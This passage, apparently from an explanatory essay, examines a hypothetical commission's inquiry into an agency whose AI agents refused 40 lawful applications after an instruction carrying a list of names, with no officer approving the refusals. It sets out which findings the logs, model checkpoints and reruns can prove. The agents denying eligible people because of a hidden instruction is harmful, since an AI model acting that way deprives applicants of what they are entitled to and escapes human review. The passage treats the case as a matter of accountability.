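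Guilty officials also have privacy rights, and one could ask the agency to erase their name from the March instruction. Someone outside the agency should decide such requests, and nobody should erase anything relevant to an open inquiry. If an official says the entry is false, the agency can append a correction. Similarly, under the current German text of the *Stasi-Unterlagen-Gesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1991), the archive adds a separate sheet to a Stasi file when someone disputes its contents.

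### What the commission can prove about the 40 refusals

Suppose the copies match the checkpoints, the authorization server's log is complete for March, and the provider still offers the same model version.

| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents refuse the 40 applications? | Proved | Log, letters and checkpoints |
| Did an officer approve the refusals? | Proved that nobody did | No matching approvals in a complete log |
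| Did the applicants meet the legal conditions? | Proved | A review of the 40 files |
| Did the list cause the refusals? | Very likely | Reruns with and without the list |
| Did the order come through the office of the agency head? | Proved | Instruction entry, stored model traffic and a government-wide login service |
| Did the head personally send it? | Undecided | Several people used the account |
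| Were there other unlawful refusals? | Undecided | Agents or staff may have used unrecorded channels |

The agency's claim that an officer approved every refusal in March is therefore false.

Political selection is harder to establish from the log, because the list contains names but no reason for choosing them. The commission could ask the applicants about their politics, though it should let them decline, since their answers would create another list of opposition supporters. If all 40 said they supported the opposition and 30% of all applicants did, the chance of picking such a list at random would be 0.3⁴⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰. That would rule out coincidence, but it would not show who chose the names or whether that person used party membership or something closely related, such as attendance at a protest.

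The order came through an account that the old head, the deputy and two assistants could all use, and the deputy now runs the agency. The commission can't tell from the log which of them sent the list, so it has to question all four under oath.
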